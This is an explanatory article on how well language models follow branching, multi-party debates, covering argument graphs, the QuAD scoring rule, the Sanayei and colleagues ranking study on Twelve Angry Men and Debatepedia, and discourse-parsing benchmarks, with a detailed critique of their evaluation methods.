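# Limits of language model reasoning in non-linear, multi-party debates

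## What makes a debate non-linear, and how its arguments are scored

A large language model is a program that learns, from a great deal of text, to predict which words come next. People increasingly use these models as judges, for example to grade essays, pick the better of two replies, or decide which side of a debate had the stronger case. Tests of their reasoning have mostly used problems with a single sequence of steps, such as sums and logic puzzles. Arguments between people seldom follow a single sequence. One speaker might raise two objections at once, the next might answer only one of them, and a third might answer the other twenty minutes later.

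Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies disputes mathematically. It represents a debate as an argument graph, where points are arguments and arrows show which arguments attack or support others. In a linear debate, each turn answers the one just before it, so the graph is a chain. A debate is non-linear when its graph branches. Several arguments may bear on one claim (fan-in), or one argument may bear on several claims (fan-out). An example of fan-out is the argument that a city has no money left, which counts against both a new bridge and a new library.

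Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, describe their work as the first systematic test of whether language models can reason over such graphs when they see only the dialogue. Their introduction stresses both kinds of branching, but their data contain only fan-in. Every graph has at least one argument that two or more others point at, but no argument points at more than one other. Their results therefore don't show how models handle a single remark that bears on several disputes.

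### Shape, speakers and judges

The number of speakers does not determine the shape of the graph. Two lawyers can produce a graph that branches at every point, while six people taking turns on a topic can produce a plain chain. "Multi-party" means only that a debate has more than two speakers. The jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, one of the sources Sanayei and colleagues use, is both multi-party and non-linear.

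The number of judges also varies independently. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, assembled six debate datasets that differ in this respect. In one, drawn from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, the only judge is the person who opened the discussion, and the outcome is whether a given branch of replies changed that person's view. In another, a live audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support wins. A third consists of US Supreme Court cases, in which a bench of judges decides for or against the petitioner.

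People often conflate these properties and mistake a result about one for a result about another. If a model does badly on a long transcript with twelve speakers, the cause may be the branching, but the model may also have lost track of who was talking, or the text may have been too long for it. Similarly, if a panel of judges beats a single judge, that is evidence about pooling verdicts, but it does not by itself show whether any judge on the panel followed the graph.

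The word "debate" also covers two research programmes with different aims. In an oversight debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and try to persuade a weaker judge, which may be a human or a model. The hope is that the judge can then reach a sound verdict on a question too hard to settle alone. In a multi-agent debate, several models exchange answers and reasons over rounds to reach a better joint answer. Unlike oversight debaters, these models are free to change their answers and may not need a judge.

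### Attack, support and reinstatement

An argument attacks another when it contradicts the other's conclusion or denies one of its premises, and supports another when it gives backing for it. An attack can also affect arguments it does not target directly, and graphs are useful for tracking these effects. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. The first argument is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so she must have a large phone bill. The second is that she has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. The third is that she is a singer, so she has no speech disorder. The third argument does not mention the bill, but it defeats the only objection to the first argument. The recovery of an attacked argument when its attacker is defeated is called reinstatement.

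Grounded semantics, a cautious rule that labels each argument accepted, rejected or undecided from the attacks alone, fully restores the argument about the bill once it has been defended. Rahwan and colleagues found that people restored a defended argument only in part. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, with usable data from 103 participants, who rated conclusions on a seven-point scale from certainly false to certainly true. The average rating was 5.61 when the first argument stood alone and 5.21 after both its attacker and its defender had appeared.

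Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues advise against taking this as evidence for graded scoring, in which an argument that has met an objection never quite regains its original score. Hearing one objection may instead prompt people to think of others that nobody has answered. The researchers tried two variations to test explanations of this sort. Showing all three arguments at once gave ratings similar to those from showing them in sequence. Telling participants the relevant background rules beforehand raised the ratings overall, but a gap remained. They conclude that the data support, at best, the narrow principle that an unattacked argument is better off than an attacked one, and that other explanations are still open.

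### The QuAD score

Sanayei and colleagues use a graded scoring rule called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate) as their answer key. The rule comes from engineering. In *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation*, Baroni, Romano and colleagues (2015) wanted software that could take a diagram of the pros and cons of several designs and suggest the best one. One of their case studies was the choice of foundations for a building on former industrial land.

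Each argument begins with a starting weight v0 between 0 and 1. The graph must contain no loops, so that some arguments have nothing pointing at them. Those keep their starting weight, and the calculation works forward from them. Write v1, v2 and so on for the final scores of the arguments that point at the one under examination. If all of them are attackers, its score is

v0 × (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × …

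If all of them are supporters, its score is

1 − (1 − v0) × (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × …

If an argument has both attackers and supporters, the rule averages the first expression, computed from the attackers, and the second, computed from the supporters.

An attacker with score 0.5 removes half of an argument's remaining strength, and a supporter with score 0.5 closes half of the remaining distance to 1. Each further attacker has less strength to remove. Because the formulas use final scores, a weak objection lowers an argument's score less than a strong one does, and a good reply to an objection weakens it.

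Sanayei and colleagues print the same formulas in an appendix and apply them to a debate on random breath tests for drivers, with every starting weight at 0.5. The main claim is that the tests deter drunk driving. One argument attacks it and scores 0.75 because it has a supporter of its own. Three arguments support the main claim, with scores of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The last two score lower because each has an attacker. The attack side gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the support side gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.859. The main claim's score is the average of the two, 0.4922, as in the appendix. This is close to its starting weight of 0.5 because the three supporters almost offset the attacker.

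Baroni and colleagues show that when an argument faces attackers and supporters of equal number and strength, its final score equals its starting weight only if that weight is 0.5. They conclude that 0.5 is the right value for someone with no prior leaning. Their engineers, however, wanted the starting weights to record how important the experts they consulted considered each argument. If every weight is 0.5, the score reflects only an argument's position in the graph, so a silly objection that nobody bothers to answer lowers the score of the argument it attacks as much as a serious one that nobody can answer.

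### What a transcript leaves out

To make their graphs readable for a model, Sanayei and colleagues deleted all the arrows and listed the arguments in chronological order, numbering each one. The model has to work out the links from the wording, much as someone reading the minutes of a meeting does. A small invented example shows how much can go wrong.

Four people discuss a bridge. One proposes building it (a). Another objects to the cost (b), and a third objects that the site floods (d). Then somebody says "there would be tolls" (c), meaning to answer the cost objection. So b and d attack a, and c attacks b. Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5. Nothing attacks c or d, so both stay at 0.5. The cost objection (b) falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the proposal (a) falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1875.

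Reinstatement is visible in these numbers. Without the flooding argument, the cost objection alone would lower the proposal's score from 0.5 to 0.25, and the remark about tolls would raise it back to 0.375. The recovery is partial, as it was for the people in the experiments, but it becomes complete if every starting weight is 1 instead of 0.5. Baroni and colleagues prove that with these weights, in a loop-free graph with attacks only, QuAD gives a score of 1 to exactly the arguments that grounded semantics accepts and 0 to all the rest.

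However, the remark "there would be tolls" is not explicitly linked to the cost. It came straight after the point about flooding, so one listener might think the tolls would pay for flood repairs. Another, who dislikes paying to cross rivers, might take it as a new objection to the bridge. A third might take it as a new argument for the bridge, since tolls bring in money. The table gives the scores under each reading and three measures of how far that reading departs from the intended one.

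| What the listener takes the remark about tolls to do | a (bridge) | b (cost) | c (tolls) | d (flooding) | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the cost objection (intended) | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack the flooding objection | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Attack the proposal | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
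| Support the proposal | 0.4375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau are rank correlations, which measure agreement between two orderings from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match, with 0 meaning no relation. Rho compares each item's position in the two lists, so one item far out of place lowers it considerably. Tau compares the number of pairs of items that are in the same order in both lists with the number in opposite order. The tau values in the table include the standard correction for ties.

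F1 measures how well someone has recovered the links themselves. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of predicted links that are right and recall is the share of true links that were predicted. Sanayei and colleagues count a link as right only if both arguments and the type of link are correct. Each mistaken listener gets two of the three links right, so each has an F1 of 0.67.

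The listener who connects the tolls with the flooding has the worst rank correlation (rho) but gives the proposal the right score, because the error only swaps the two objections. The listener who hears a new objection gives the proposal a third of its correct score, but rho falls much less because the proposal already ranked last. The last two listeners give the proposal scores that differ by a factor of seven, yet they get identical results on every measure. A moderate correlation can therefore hide a serious error about the main claim, or come from an error that doesn't affect the main claim, though this doesn't make the measures bad.

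The breath-test debate contains a similar ambiguity. One participant argues that there is little evidence that random tests deter anybody. In the dataset's graph, this contribution supports an earlier argument against the tests, but it could equally be read as a direct attack on the main claim. On that reading, the main claim keeps its score of 0.4922, while the earlier argument drops from 0.75 to 0.5 and no longer ranks first alone. Human annotators face these choices too, and their agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored 0.74 for the play and 0.70 for the collection of online debates that includes this one.

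The formula also produces ties. When all arguments start with the same weight, any argument that no other argument attacks or supports ends at exactly 0.5. This applies to four of the eight arguments in the breath-test debate. The models had to list the arguments from strongest to weakest, one per line, but the formula gives no correct order among those four.

### How much depends on the formula

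Sanayei and colleagues chose QuAD partly because they believe its principles match human judgement. The experiments on reinstatement give some evidence for this, with the reservations above. Other parts of the rule look more like conventions, especially the averaging step, which makes the score jump. If the bridge debate gained one weak supporter of the proposal, with a score of 0.01, the attack side would still be 0.1875, but the support side would now count as 0.505. The average would be about 0.346, so a nearly worthless argument would almost double the main claim's score. Baroni and colleagues noticed this behaviour and partly defended it, on the ground that an argument for which nobody can find any support deserves a heavy penalty. They left open whether the penalty suits every context.

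In *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*, Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed a variant, DF-QuAD, that removes the jump. It compares the combined attackers with the combined supporters, then moves the starting weight up or down according to the difference. The weak supporter now raises the proposal's score from 0.1875 to 0.1925, which seems about right. Hearing the tolls as support for the bridge still doubles the score, to 0.375, so that difference between listeners does not come from the averaging.

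There are many more such formulas, and they can disagree on very small graphs. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim with a starting weight of 0.5, one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. It reports that four published formulas give the claim 0.62, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.19. The 0.62 appears to be an error, since the formula as printed yields about 0.35, but the other three figures match their formulas. DF-QuAD gives the 0.19, and the original QuAD, which the paper does not include, would give 0.345.

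These gaps can change the order of the arguments as well as their scores. The claim ranks above its stronger supporter, which scores 0.2, when QuAD gives it 0.345, but below that supporter when DF-QuAD gives it 0.19. A model that ranked the claim higher would therefore be right under QuAD and wrong under DF-QuAD, even though its reading of the debate was the same.

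## Ranking arguments in a jury play and in online debates

Sanayei and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether a language model can follow a branching debate. They gave four models only a numbered list of each debate's arguments, asked them to rank the arguments, and compared the results with the ranking QuAD produces from the full graph. With the best prompts, the models did better than chance, but their rankings were still far from full agreement with QuAD's. Whether this shows poor reasoning depends on details of the data and the answer key, some of which appear only in the paper's appendices.

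### The debates

The debates come from NoDE, a collection that Cabrio and Villata built so that researchers could try argumentation software on real text (*Towards a Benchmark of Natural Language Arguments*, 2014). One part covers *Twelve Angry Men*, in which eleven jurors in a homicide trial initially favor a guilty verdict and one dissenter makes them doubt it. The jurors vote at the end of each act, so there is one graph per act, and the three graphs contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments.

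The other part, which Sanayei and colleagues call DebatePedia, comes from Debatepedia and ProCon, two online encyclopedias of pro and con arguments. Each debate opens with its title rephrased as a statement, such as "Coca can be classified as a narcotic", and users' contributions follow in chronological order. The researchers used three of the 22 debates as examples in their prompts and tested the models on the other 19, which average 13 arguments each.

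These texts are much tidier than real speech. Cabrio and Villata left out lines of the play that could not stand alone as arguments, added missing context to the rest, and spelled out what words like "that" referred to. For example, they changed "Nobody has to prove that!" to "Nobody has to prove [that he is not guilty]". The models also saw no speakers' names, so they never had to keep track of twelve jurors. The test therefore has little bearing on the difficulties that many speakers create.

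The graphs are also simple, as Cabrio and Villata themselves remark. According to the counts in the appendix to the ranking study, each graph has exactly one link fewer than it has arguments, which gives 80 links for 83 arguments over the three acts and 260 for 282 over the 22 online debates. Because the graphs also lack fan-out, each one is a tree, with one claim at the root and every other argument answering exactly one argument. The trees branch only where several arguments answer the same one, and some arguments receive as many as 11 direct replies.

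NoDE also contains an extended version of the Debatepedia debates that would have tested fan-out. Its coca debate has 22 links among 17 arguments, so at least one argument must bear on more than one other. Sanayei and colleagues used the basic version, in which the same debate has 14 links among 15 arguments.

### The models and the prompts

The four models were GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic), Command R+ (Cohere) and Llama 3 70B (Meta), all released in 2024. Each model ran three times on every debate with each of six prompts, at a setting that adds some randomness to the output. The published scores are averages over the runs.

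The plain prompt was a request to rank the arguments by their "logical strength" and by the attacks and supports between them, one per line, with no other text. Two other prompts placed examples before the same request. One had a single debate with its correct ranking, and the other had three. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from the prompt without further training.

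The remaining three prompts used chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In the version without examples, the model first commented on each argument's strength and on which earlier arguments it supported or attacked. It then listed these links and ranked the arguments. The other two versions included one and three worked examples, respectively, each showing the analysis of the links, the list of links and the correct ranking.

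None of the prompts contained the QuAD formula, so a model could only infer from the examples how attacks and supports should be combined, or use its own criteria for a strong argument.

### How well the rankings matched

The table gives the average Spearman's rho of the four models.

| Prompt | Debatepedia | Act 1 (39 arguments) | Act 2 (33) | Act 3 (11) | Average of the acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
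| Plain | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| One solved example | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning steps, no example | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning steps, one worked example | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning steps, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau converts directly into the share of argument pairs ranked in the right order. On Debatepedia, tau rose from 0.09 with the plain prompt to 0.42 with three worked examples, or from about 55% of pairs to about 71%. On the play, the best average tau was 0.26, or about 63% of pairs.

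Asking for reasoning steps helped on both sets of debates. Adding three worked examples raised rho by a further 0.14 on Debatepedia but by only 0.04 on the play. All the examples came from Debatepedia, so this difference would be expected if the models were partly learning what that site's debates look like. For instance, the opening claim always comes first there, and three examples might be enough for a model to pick up where that claim tends to rank.

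Individual models' scores were inconsistent. GPT-4o had the highest score on Debatepedia, 0.54, and Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest on the play, 0.43. Claude scored 0.43 with one worked example but only 0.36 with three. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored −0.11 on the first act and 0.19 on the second, while Claude scored 0.26 on the first and −0.16 on the second.

Sanayei and colleagues conclude that shorter debates consistently give better results. The evidence for this is weak, though it may well be true. The play supplies only three graphs, and the longest did as well as or better than the second longest with every prompt. Chance also affects the short third act most. If 11 arguments were ranked at random, rho would typically be about 0.32 above or below zero, compared with 0.16 for 39 arguments. Averaging over models and runs reduces this noise, but by less than it seems to if the models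 share the same misreadings. Comparing Debatepedia with the long acts doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a play and an encyclopedia differ in many other ways. The 22 online debates range from 7 to 25 arguments and could have been compared with each other, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The paper also estimates that each model had to make nearly 50,000 comparisons between pairs of arguments. This number reasonably describes the workload, but it is a poor measure of the amount of evidence because the comparisons come from the same 22 graphs, each presented 18 times.

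### How well the models recovered the links

The three prompts with reasoning steps produced a list of links as well as a ranking, so Sanayei and colleagues could compare the lists with the true graphs. These are the average F1 scores.

| Prompt | Debatepedia | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| One worked example | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
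| Three worked examples | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The models recovered the short third act much better than the two long acts when given examples, but did worst on it without them, so here too the effect of length is not consistent.

The drop in the first act from 0.56 to 0.45 is partly due to the averages covering different models. Command R+ produced no valid list of links for any act when given one example, so the averages in that row cover only the other three models. Without Command R+ in either row, the average over the three acts is 0.59 with both one and three examples.

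Part of the improvement from examples may come from learning the convention that each argument in these graphs has at most one target, which three examples are enough to show. On Debatepedia without examples, precision was 0.24 and recall 0.48, so the models proposed roughly twice as many links as the graphs contain. With three examples, both figures were 0.71, so the number of links was about right. If a model treats the remark about tolls as an answer to both the cost objection and the flooding objection, the extra link counts as an error, even if a sensible listener might agree with it.

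The score of 0.71 is hard to judge because there is no human score to compare it with. The annotators' kappa values measure agreement on an easier task. Cabrio and Villata describe a second annotator labelling a sample of existing argument pairs, 100 from the online debates and 40 from the play. Two people might agree that one argument attacks another and still disagree about whether the speaker meant to answer the one it attacks.

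Sanayei and colleagues also observe that the prompts that gave the best links gave the best rankings, and suggest that capturing the structure helps with ranking. The averages fit this, but some individual models do not. On Debatepedia without examples, Command R+ had an F1 of only 0.09, by far the lowest of the four models, but the highest rho, at 0.47. GPT-4o recovered links almost equally well with one worked example (F1 of 0.74) and with three (0.73), while its rho rose from 0.33 to 0.54. The extra examples seem to have changed how GPT-4o turned links into a ranking, but not how well it identified the links.

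A model can rank arguments poorly because it misreads who answers whom, or because it reads this correctly but weighs the arguments by a rule other than QuAD's. One could separate these causes by applying QuAD to the links each model listed and comparing the resulting ranking with the answer key. If that ranking were good and the model's own ranking bad, the problem would be the weighing. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

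### Order, length and position

To test how much the models depended on argument order, Sanayei and colleagues reshuffled each debate five times and tested Llama 3 70B again. The graph and every QuAD score stayed the same, so a reader who had fully worked out the graph would give the same ranking as before, apart from ties.

| Prompt | Debatepedia, original order | Debatepedia, reshuffled | Play, original order | Play, reshuffled |
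|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| One solved example | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning steps, no example | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Reasoning steps, one worked example | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Reasoning steps, three worked examples | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Rho fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The researchers infer that the models rely more on the natural flow of the dialogue than on the underlying graph. The drop shows that order affected Llama's results, but order is also good evidence about the graph, because people usually respond to something that was just said. A human reader would struggle with reshuffled minutes too. This test cannot show whether Llama ignored the links or used order as a clue to them.

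The shuffling used topological sorting, which lists the points of a graph so that no arrow runs backwards. Here the arrows run from a reply to the argument it answers, so the standard version puts every reply before its target. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers reversed this order. If they did not, Llama received each debate with the opening claim at or near the end, while the prompts with reasoning steps instructed it to look for links to arguments "appearing before" each one. Some of the drop would then be due to a misleading instruction.

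The paper also reports length and position biases, by which it means differences in how accurately the models ranked arguments of different lengths and positions, not a preference for long or early arguments. Sanayei and colleagues divided the arguments of each Debatepedia debate into quarters by length, and separately by position, and computed the correlation within each quarter. With the plain prompt, rho was 0.42 among the shortest arguments, 0.26 and 0.11 in the middle quarters, and 0.24 among the longest. By position, from earliest to latest, it was 0.18, 0.31, −0.04 and 0.19. With three worked examples, rho ranged from 0.63 to 0.69 across the length quarters and from 0.41 to 0.72 across the position quarters.

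The third quarter had the worst score, which is hard to reconcile with the suggested explanation that position matters because later arguments come with more context. The quarters are also very small, with about three arguments each in a debate of 13. With three items and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and if all three are tied it cannot be computed. Quarters with no defined correlation may have been left out of the averages, which might explain why three worked examples gave at least 0.63 in every length quarter but only 0.46 for whole debates. Without knowing whether they were, it seems unwise to read much into the changes from one quarter to the next.

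### Larger models and a reasoning model

Larger models did better when Sanayei and colleagues compared three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). With three worked examples, rho was 0.38, 0.45 and 0.56 on Debatepedia, and 0.31, 0.35 and 0.44 on the play. The largest model belongs to a slightly later release, Llama 3.1, so size may not be the only cause.

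But the prompt made a bigger difference than model size. On Debatepedia, the 405-billion-parameter model scored only 0.08 with the plain prompt, much less than the smallest model scored with three worked examples. This suggests that the plain prompt doesn't measure a fixed ability to follow debates. It may leave the model to guess what kind of ranking the researchers want.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek R1, a model with 685 billion parameters that its developers trained to reason at length before answering. On Debatepedia, it scored below the average of the four main models with every prompt. It scored −0.13 against their 0.32 with reasoning steps and no example, and 0.28 against 0.46 with three worked examples. The researchers describe R1 as equal to the strongest of the four on the play, but the results in their chart are more mixed. On the play, R1 scored below the four-model average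 with one solved example (0.15 against 0.24) and above it with three worked examples (0.42 against 0.35).

They conclude that training for step-by-step reasoning does not by itself make a model robust on branching debates. But they report that R1 often broke the required output format, and they don't explain how they scored those answers. An answer the scoring program can't read is a kind of failure, but it isn't evidence that R1 misunderstood the debate. With every prompt, R1 scored higher on the play than on the online debates, but they average the play scores over all three acts, so the results don't show how well it did on the long acts.

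### Whether a low correlation means poor reasoning

No human readers ranked the same lists, so nobody knows what score a careful person would get. People who accept QuAD's principles can still disagree about how good a particular argument is, and the ranking depends heavily on that judgment.

Sanayei and colleagues present the equal starting weights in their answer key as a neutral choice that lets models approach the debate without prior judgments about the arguments. But they prompt the models to rank arguments by "logical strength", without telling them to treat all arguments as equally good at the outset. This wording encourages models to use background knowledge about the content.

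In the breath-test debate, one argument cites a report from the US Centers for Disease Control, which found 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in states with sobriety checkpoints. Another argument attacks it by quoting an unnamed critic who complains that campaigners target ordinary people who have had a glass or two of sherry. No argument answers the critic, so QuAD gives the complaint 0.5 and the crash statistics 0.25. A model that ranked the statistics higher would lose marks, even if it correctly identified which arguments attacked which.

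Suppose a reader makes no errors in recovering this graph or applying the QuAD formula, but starts with different weights, giving 0.8 to the four arguments that cite a named study or official body and 0.4 to the other four. The table compares the resulting scores with the key.

| Argument | Score in the key | Score with unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving (main claim) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
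| 2. A European review supports deterrence | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3. Many countries saw no real fall | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4. A Maryland survey found no deterrent effect | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5. Crashes fell by 20% in states with checkpoints | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 6. Repeat offenders will not respond | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 7. Canada's Justice Department prefers random tests | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 8. Most offenders are caught in other ways | 0.50 | 0.40 |

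The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.40, a little below the models' best average on Debatepedia. Milder weights of 0.7 and 0.5 would give 0.82, so the size of the effect depends on how strongly the reader feels about sources. This doesn't show that the models reasoned this way, and their imperfect F1 scores show that they also misread links. But a model could read the graph flawlessly and still get a correlation of 0.4, so that number alone doesn't show that a model failed to follow the debate.

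The four arguments tied at 0.5 in the key also complicate the scoring. Sanayei and colleagues print these four in numerical order in the correct ranking and don't explain whether their scoring allowed for ties. If it did, even a perfect list could reach a rho of only 0.93. If it accepted only the printed order, a model that ranked everything else correctly but listed the tied arguments in reverse would score 0.74, and one that just listed the numbers from 1 to 8 would score 0.43. The solved examples presumably also listed tied arguments in numerical order, so they may have taught the models to do the same, which would raise their scores without improving their grasp of the debate.

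The choice of formula may matter less than these problems, at least in this example. DF-QuAD, the variant that removes QuAD's jump, gives the main claim 0.484 instead of 0.492 and leaves the order of all eight arguments unchanged. The two formulas differ only for arguments that have both attackers and supporters, or whose attackers or supporters do. The rankings could differ in debates with many such arguments, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one formula.

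The models may also have seen the material before. The play is famous, and the NoDE files, with every link labelled, have been free to download since 2014. Sanayei and colleagues noticed that models with a fairly good score on an act under the plain prompt (above 0.2) often did very well (0.43 to 0.56) when given solved examples. They suggest that the examples might have led the models to retrieve memorised data. The pattern could also arise without memorisation, since a model that happens to read one act well should do well on it with any prompt. If memorisation did play a part, it probably raised the scores in the table above what the models' true ability would have produced. It would help more with the links than with the ranking, because NoDE contains the links but no QuAD scores.

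All these results describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. There seems to be no published rerun of the test on 2026 models, though one could easily have gone unnoticed.

In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) compared starting weights on 384 discussions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds. They used language models to extract a graph from each discussion, applied a graded scoring rule, and predicted that the person had changed their mind if the score of the original opinion moved by at least 0.3. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a method rates a random discussion that changed a mind above a random one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. Equal starting weights gave an AUC of 0.56, while weights from a model trained to judge an argument's relevance to the topic gave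 0.47.

This is only weak evidence against assuming that any weights based on content would make a better answer key, since changing someone's mind is different from having the better argument, and every method was close to chance. The comparison may also favour equal weights because the prediction rule counts a rise in the opinion's score, as well as a fall, as a change of mind. With equal weights, the opinion started at 1 and could only fall, whereas an opinion that started lower could rise and trigger the wrong prediction.

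Bhargava and colleagues also asked two newer language models, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-oss 20B, to make the prediction directly from the discussion. Both were near chance, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.50, and giving them the extracted links barely changed these figures. Both models are small, and GPT-oss had proposed the links, so any errors it made when first reading a discussion would have been included in its prompt.

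## Working out who is answering whom

Drawing an argument graph from a transcript requires first deciding which earlier remark each new remark responds to. The ranking experiment tested this step only on tidy texts without speakers' names. Researchers who study conversation test it on rawer material, such as chat logs and television scripts. They call the task discourse parsing, and it includes identifying the kind of response. Language models with no special training find most of the right targets, but the right target is usually the line just before. The models do much worse at identifying the kind of response.

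### Links and relations

A discourse parser links each utterance to an earlier one and then names the relation between them. The studies below use sets of 16 relations, including question-answer pair, comment, explanation, contrast and correction. The studies report two F1 scores. Link F1 counts a link as correct if it joins the right two utterances, while full F1 also requires the right relation.

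An invented example shows how much the accepted arguments depend on which remark each speaker is answering. Ana, Ben and Chloe speak in rotation at a council meeting, so the order of speakers doesn't show who is answering whom. Ana proposes a bridge, Ben objects to the cost, and Chloe changes the subject to the library. Each of the next four remarks objects to an earlier one. The table shows what each remark responds to and whether it is accepted under grounded semantics. The last column gives the result for a listener who assumes that every remark attacks the one before it.

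| Remark | Responds to | Accepted with the right links | Accepted if each remark attacks the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. We should build the bridge | nothing | no | yes |
| 2. It costs too much | 1 | yes | no |
| 3. The library should open on Sundays | nothing | yes | yes |
| 4. Tolls would cover it | 2 | no | no |
| 5. Nobody would come | 3 | no | yes |
| 6. Drivers would just take the old road | 4 | yes | no |
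| 7. Students would | 5 | yes | yes |

The listener finds one of the five real links and adds five false ones, for a link F1 of 0.18. These errors reverse the verdict on the bridge. With the right links, the bridge loses because the tolls would not work, so the cost objection stands.

The mistakes are easy to make, because "nobody would come" sounds like a prediction that the tolls will put people off when it comes straight after a remark about tolls. The remark about the old road then sounds like a reason to agree with that prediction, so the wrong link can also make an attack look like support.

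### Reasoning models on chat and games

*BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025) tested language models on three collections of real conversations. In STAC, players trade resources in an online board game. Molweni comes from a chat channel where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. In the third, one person tells another what to build in Minecraft. The Minecraft conversations have only two participants, so they are not multi-party, but an instruction may follow on from something several lines back.

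STAC contains both kinds of branching, including the fan-out that the ranking experiment lacked. In one exchange, a player asks if anyone has clay, three others say they have none, and the first player replies "oh well" to all three.

Most of the models were reasoning models, including several sizes of Qwen3 (Alibaba), DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5-mini (OpenAI). The researchers gave the models each conversation one utterance at a time. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, the links the model had already proposed, the new utterance and the names of the 16 relations. It did not define the relations or include solved examples.

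Li and Carenini compared the results with those of specialised parsers, which are usually smaller models trained on thousands of labelled utterances from the same collection. The table also includes a stronger parser that their comparison leaves out. Fan, Li and Zhu (2025) built it from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification*.

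| System | STAC link | STAC full | Molweni link | Molweni full | Minecraft link | Minecraft full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (not a reasoning model) | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Best trained parser in Li and Carenini's comparison | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
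| Parser by Fan and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.66 | – | – |

Dividing the full score by the link score gives the share of correct links that also have the right relation. On STAC, this is about 59% for GPT-5-mini and 84% for the parser by Fan and colleagues. The prompted models therefore do worse than the parser both at finding links and at labeling their relations.

Reasoning helped more with labelling the relations between utterances than with finding which utterances were linked. When Li and Carenini turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its full F1 on STAC rose from 0.17 to 0.31, while its link F1 rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. On Molweni, no reasoning model matched the link F1 of 0.64 that an earlier study got from ChatGPT with a carefully engineered prompt.

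Some of the gap probably arises because prompted models don't know the annotators' conventions. A trained parser has seen examples of how the annotators of its collection distinguish an elaboration from a continuation, while a prompted model is given only the names of the two relations. Solved examples greatly improved link recovery in the jury play and the online debates, and they might do the same here.

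Li and Carenini also tested giving a model the correct links from earlier in the conversation instead of the ones it had proposed. They describe the improvement as modest and conclude that early mistakes do little damage to later predictions. This fits STAC, where GPT-5-mini's full F1 rose by only 0.01. But on Minecraft it rose from 0.32 to 0.46, and DeepSeek R1's rose from 0.34 to 0.49. Both models' link scores on Minecraft barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from better relation labels. The correct links may have served as examples of how the annotators use each label. Without them, the models may also have been copying their own earlier labelling mistakes.

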